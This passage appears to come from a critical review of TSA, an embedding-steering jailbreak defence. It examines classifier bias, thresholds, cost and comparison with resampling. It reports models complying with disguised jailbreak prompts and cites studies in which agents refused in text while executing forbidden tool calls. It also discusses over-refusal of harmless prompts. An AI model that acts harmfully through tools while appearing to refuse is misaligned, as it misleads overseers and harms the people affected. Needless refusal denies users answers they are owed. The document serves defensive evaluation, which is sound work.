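The second scorer should come from a different developer than the model it scores. In their first run, Waibl and colleagues found that a small Mistral model did suspiciously well at detecting harmful text written by another Mistral model. After an unrelated model paraphrased that text, the small model's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while the other systems' rates hardly changed. Qwen3Guard would therefore be a poor choice for scoring Qwen3's responses. The TSA results have a similar overlap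 because OpenAI developed both GPT-OSS and the moderation classifier, so GPT-OSS's low number of flags may partly reflect a shared definition of harm.

### Scorers that change or disappear

A company can change a hosted classifier without telling its users. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the toxicity ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests. Saglam and Kalogerias knew of this problem and reran all the methods they compared with TIDE instead of copying the published scores.

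OpenAI's classifier has changed as well. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of hate-speech detection in German newspaper comments, used the June 2024 version, which had 11 categories, none of them for illicit behaviour. Polite instructions for a crime could have received a much lower harm score then than they do now. A further update would change TSA's search as well as the grades, because a different set of responses would score below 0.1.

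Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective API's last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the TIDE experiments exactly. TIDE can use any scorer that returns a continuous score, but results with a new one won't be comparable with the published figures. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but these don't cover the new continuations that TIDE would generate.

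They also question how to read these scores, which Jigsaw calibrated on a set in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.5 therefore means a 50% chance of toxicity only where about half the texts are toxic. If 10% of texts are toxic, a text with that score has about a 10% chance of being toxic, so TIDE's stopping threshold of 0.5 is stricter on mild prompts than it appears.

### Repeated requests, short responses and the threshold

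A refusal that quotes the harmful request can score high, so some of the 895 prompts flagged without TSA may already have led to refusals. In those cases, TSA could remove the flag by producing a refusal without the quotation, which would improve the results without preventing any harm. Saglam and Kalogerias do not say how many flagged responses were refusals. Reading one response for each flagged prompt would settle the question, and at about 100 words each, that would mean reading about 90,000 words.

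The 128-token limit can leave harmful text unscored. Saglam and Kalogerias consider the limit sufficient because any harmful passage within those tokens produces a high score. That is reasonable for a response that starts answering immediately, but WildJailbreak's prompts are often requests for stories and role-play, where the dangerous part may come after a long opening. A step that only lengthens the opening would lower the score without making the full response safer.

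GPT-OSS and Qwen3 can write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning counted towards the 128-token limit, the classifier may have seen little or none of some answers. Saglam and Kalogerias do not say how they handled it. The classifier doesn't require such a short limit, since even the June 2024 version accepted up to 32,768 tokens, according to *Digital Guardians*. Generating the full responses and scoring them in overlapping sections would show whether harm appears after the first 128 tokens.

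The stopping threshold of 0.1 has a weak source. Saglam and Kalogerias write that "the developers" found scores above 0.1 to be worth acting on, which could be read as meaning OpenAI's own developers. They cite a May 2025 post by a user named Abubakar on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers. One programmer's experience doesn't show that a response scoring 0.09 is safe, or that 0.1 is equally suitable for violence, self-harm and illicit advice.

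A threshold of 0.1 could still be a good choice despite its weak source. Llama reached much lower scores with little added downside at 0.01, so a developer could use a stricter threshold. A better way to set the threshold would be to have people label a sample of responses in each category, then count the misses and false alarms at several thresholds.

### Do the answers stay useful?

Saglam and Kalogerias conclude from the low harm scores on benign prompts that TSA does not impose a blanket bias towards refusal, but refusals would also have scored low.

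According to the TSA paper's account of safety training, most small changes to the embeddings lead to a refusal, so refusals are quite likely. The model can still give a safe, substantive answer under TSA, but the paper does not report how often this happens. A refusal may be perfectly acceptable when the request is openly harmful, but refusing a harmless request that only looks like a jailbreak is over-refusal, and the user loses an answer that the model should have given.

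Other researchers measure these losses directly. Lin and Zhang counted refusals of harmless prompts, and Mo and colleagues tested general knowledge. An AI judge can also rate helpfulness, but given Chittepu and colleagues' experience with GPT-4o-mini, researchers need to check its ratings against human ones before using them as evidence that answers stayed useful.

For TSA, the most informative comparison would cover only the benign prompts whose embeddings it changed, since the others keep their original answers. The published test has too few of these prompts. Llama had at most 36, and if TSA had turned the answers to four of them into refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 3% to 26%. The full WildJailbreak collection has far more benign prompts. If TSA changed the embeddings for one in ten, a sample of 5,000 would provide about 500 cases and reduce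 the margin of error to around 3 percentage points.

Human raters would read the full answers from before and after TSA without knowing which was which. They would mark each as a refusal, a partial answer or a complete one, and judge whether it was correct and answered the question. The same raters could judge how much each response to a harmful prompt would help a wrongdoer. These responses would include a random sample that scored below 0.1 before TSA, because the raters would otherwise miss harmful responses that the classifier had scored too low from the start.

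## Is it worth its cost, and where would it fail?

When TSA fixes a prompt in one step, as it usually does with Llama, it uses ten responses. Saglam and Kalogerias ran TSA on two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards, where WildJailbreak prompts that entered the loop took an average of 12.2 seconds each with Llama and 28.3 seconds with Qwen3 14B.

If only 218 of the 2,000 prompts entered the loop with Llama, as they report, the average over all prompts is

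218 × 12.2 / 2,000 ≈ 1.3 seconds

If 600 prompts entered the loop, which would fit the medians better, the average wait would be 3.7 seconds. But this test set contains only disguised harmful requests, while a public chatbot receives mostly harmless ones. If one prompt in 100 entered the loop, the average wait would be about 0.1 seconds, but the person who sent that prompt would still wait 12 seconds.

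The average also leaves out a delay that affects every user. Chatbots usually display a response while the model is still writing it, but TSA can't show anything until the whole response has been written and scored. The same is true of any filter that checks complete responses.

Some prompts take much longer than average. Saglam and Kalogerias report that TIDE took a mean of 8.99 seconds on Llama but a median of 3.25, because a few fragments needed many rounds. RAD took 1.00 second on average. The TSA results include only means, but we can estimate the worst case from the time per round. A round took about 3.7 seconds on Gemma, so a prompt that still failed after ten rounds took about 37 seconds. On Llama, ten rounds would take about two minutes.

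Saglam and Kalogerias give no times for the undefended models or for the other defences they tested on Llama, so the best available comparison is how much text each one generates. SmoothLLM generates ten responses to every prompt. TSA averages about two per prompt if 218 prompts enter the loop, and 3.7 if 600 do. RESTA generates ten copies of the first ten tokens and then continues once, so a 128-token response takes 218 tokens. AdaSteer generates a single response. TSA therefore needs less compute than SmoothLLM on average, although it is much slower on the prompts it has to fix than on the rest.

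The software that runs the model can process all eight probes in parallel, so one step should take closer to the time of three responses than of ten. Saglam and Kalogerias describe the overhead as a small constant factor. But the graphics cards still do as much computation as they would for ten responses, which leaves less capacity for other users on a busy server.

### Is the classifier the bottleneck?

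Saglam and Kalogerias's measurements contradict their claim that the delay in reaching the moderation classifier, rather than the model's own computation, is the "binding" constraint on speed. The table gives the average times for the WildJailbreak harmful prompts that entered the loop.

| Model | Total time (s) | Time without the classifier (s) | Classifier's share | Classifier time per round (s) |
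|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.1 | 10.2 | 16% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.3 | 25.4 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 10.5 | 14% | 1.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 12.4 | 9.8 | 21% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 21.1 | 13.7 | 35% | 1.3 |

Across all three sets of prompts, the classifier takes between 10% and 42% of the time, so the model always takes more than half. If the classifier took no time, Llama's total would fall only from 12.2 seconds to 10.5.

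The classifier takes roughly the same time per round whichever model it is used with. Its share of the total time is largest for Gemma because Gemma is fast. Better graphics cards would speed up the model but not the connection to OpenAI, so the claim could become true on other hardware. Llama would have to run about six times faster before the classifier took half the total time. Running the classifier on the developer's own machine would remove the network delay, as Saglam and Kalogerias suggest.

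### Would blocking or redrawing do as well?

Anyone who can run TSA can also use its classifier to block harmful responses, which takes only one response and one classifier call per prompt, or to run best-of-N sampling. TSA generates ten responses for a single step, and best-of-N could instead draw ten responses from the unaltered prompt. If each draw is independently harmful with probability p, all ten are harmful with probability p^10.

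| Chance that one response is harmful | Chance that all ten are harmful | Average number of draws when stopping at the first safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 6.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.6 |

The last column matters because TSA stops early, so a fair comparison should let its rival stop early too. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) argues more generally that a fixed number of draws wastes computation on prompts that yield a good response quickly. For a prompt with a 50% chance of a harmful response, redrawing would take a fifth as many responses as a single TSA step and would almost never fail.

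At a temperature of 0.1, however, few prompts produce a mix of harmful and harmless responses. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1.0 a model has a 60% chance of starting with a token that leads to a harmful answer and a 40% chance of starting with one that leads to a refusal. Ten draws would all be harmful only 0.6% of the time. At 0.1, the probability of the harmful opening rises to 98.3%, and all ten draws would be harmful 84% of the time.

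Larsen found the same tendency in Llama 3.1 8B. Over five runs at each temperature, the model switched between refusal, partial answer and compliance on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0, 12.7% at 0.3 and 23.6% at 1.0. Hardware rounding differences and inconsistent labelling by the AI judge account for some of the changes at temperature 0.

These percentages probably understate how often redrawing would help, since most of the prompts got refusals every time and needed no help. Larsen also found that prompts with more compliant answers had less consistent labels, so the prompts that matter for TSA may vary more than average. His test used plain requests, and the figures could differ for WildJailbreak's disguised ones.

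The best argument for changing the input is that resampling achieves little at low temperature, when the model may keep giving nearly the same harmful response to a prompt. Shifting the embeddings can make a different response the most likely one. But a developer could also raise the temperature only when resampling and use the classifier to check each result, though this might make the responses somewhat less coherent.

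### A comparison at equal cost

The missing comparison between TSA and best-of-N matters because an elaborate method can do worse than plain sampling with the same computing budget. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found this on a different task, where programs had to be both correct and faster than a reference version. It compared best-of-N with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it is in use. A single ordinary sample succeeded 53.3% of the time, and at least one of 16 did so 99.9% of the time. The best result from test-time training, with a matched computing budget, was 30.6%. These figures do not predict how TSA would do, because TSA does not change the weights and testing a program is easier than judging harm.

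A fair test for TSA would start with the prompts whose first response scored 0.1 or more. Each method would then get nine more responses and nine more calls to the classifier:

- Redrawing at temperature 0.1 would show how much a second chance achieves by itself.
- Redrawing at temperature 1.0 would show whether more varied responses are enough.
- Keeping the safest response from randomly altered embeddings would show whether TSA needs its estimated direction.
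- TSA would take one step and use its usual eight probes.

The third option is the closest rival because it would use responses that TSA already generates. RESTA performed poorly on Llama with noise of a similar size, which suggests that most of the noisy copies often still led to harmful answers. But keeping the safest response requires only one safe copy, rather than the majority that RESTA needs.

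### What does the search offer that blocking doesn't?

Blocking a response deprives the user of a useful answer when the classifier flags something harmless, such as a fight scene in a novel, or when the request has a safe answer that the model failed to give. TSA has the model generate another response, which may be a milder scene or general advice without the dangerous details.

A developer could use both TSA and blocking. TSA computes a score for its best response, so the system could block that response if it still scores 0.1 or more at the end. For Gemma, this would keep the remaining flagged responses from users. Blocking can provide the safety by itself, so whether TSA is worth adding depends on how many useful answers it recovers.

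TSA could require a lot of computation for each useful answer. If 10% of the prompts it fixes on Llama end with a useful answer and the rest with a refusal, each useful answer takes about 90 extra responses and two minutes of processing. If half end with a useful answer, each takes about 18 extra responses and 24 seconds. Nobody has measured the actual share. If nearly all the new responses are refusals, a stock refusal would do the same job without the extra processing.

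Redrawing can also recover useful answers, and it can select for them directly if it uses a combined score for helpfulness and harm, like the one from Chittepu and colleagues. TSA's objective could include helpfulness too, but the published version covers only harm.

### Who could run it?

TSA can't stop someone from misusing an open-weight model on their own computer, because anyone who has the model's weights can run it without TSA. It suits organisations that offer a model to others and want to limit what it produces.

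Such an organisation would have to send every response to OpenAI, including those from the probes. A hospital or law firm might not be allowed to do that with confidential text, and would then need its own classifier. Usage limits can also be a problem. Saglam and Kalogerias thank Perspective's developers for raising their limit for the TIDE experiments, and a busy chatbot would need far more calls than a research project.

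The models that most need protection may also require the most compute to protect. Gemma averaged about 52 responses for each WildJailbreak prompt that entered the loop, compared with ten for Llama.

### Higher temperatures, longer answers and conversations

At temperatures well above the 0.1 used in the tests, TSA would probably have to average several responses per score, as TIDE did at 1.0. With eight responses per score, one step would take 80 responses instead of ten. TIDE needed slightly fewer rounds per fragment with this averaging, but for Qwen3 the total number of continuations per fragment still rose from about 15 to 97.

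Longer answers also make the search slower. If generation time grows in proportion to length, a Llama prompt that took 12.2 seconds with 128-token responses would take about 84 seconds with 1,000-token ones. Scoring only the beginning of each answer during the search would save time, but the finished answer would still need to be checked.

In a conversation, the model's input includes all earlier turns, so it can grow well beyond the longest prompt in the TSA tests, which had 614 tokens. A conversation of 2,000 tokens would give Llama an embedding matrix of about 8.2 million numbers, and the expected cosine between the estimated direction and the true gradient would fall to about 0.001. A step of 1.3 would move each row by about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for an average WildJailbreak prompt, so the step size might have to grow with the conversation. Developers would also have to decide whether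 to keep the altered embeddings for the next turn or restore the originals.

Any defence also needs testing against people who know how it works, and Saglam and Kalogerias report no such test of TSA.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. It does this with a tool call, a structured command that a program carries out. The command may be harmful even when the accompanying text looks safe.

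*Mind the GAP* (2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying out the forbidden action with a tool call. This happened in 219 cases even when the system prompt stressed safety. If TSA's classifier saw only the text, the refusal would probably score below 0.1 and the search would stop at once.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how models handled the same kinds of requests in chat and with tools. In the worst case, a model behaved differently with tools on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe. This is discouraging for TSA, which probably works by making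 the model's existing refusals more likely.

To protect an agent, TSA would need a classifier that can judge actions, including whether an ordinary-looking command is harmful in context. TSA's search generates ten responses to fix a prompt in one step, and if each contained a tool call that ran immediately, the agent could act ten times before TSA had chosen a response. The system would have to hold every call until the search ended, or run it in a simulated environment. When a task takes many actions, each depending on the result of the last, the agent might have to repeat the search for every action.
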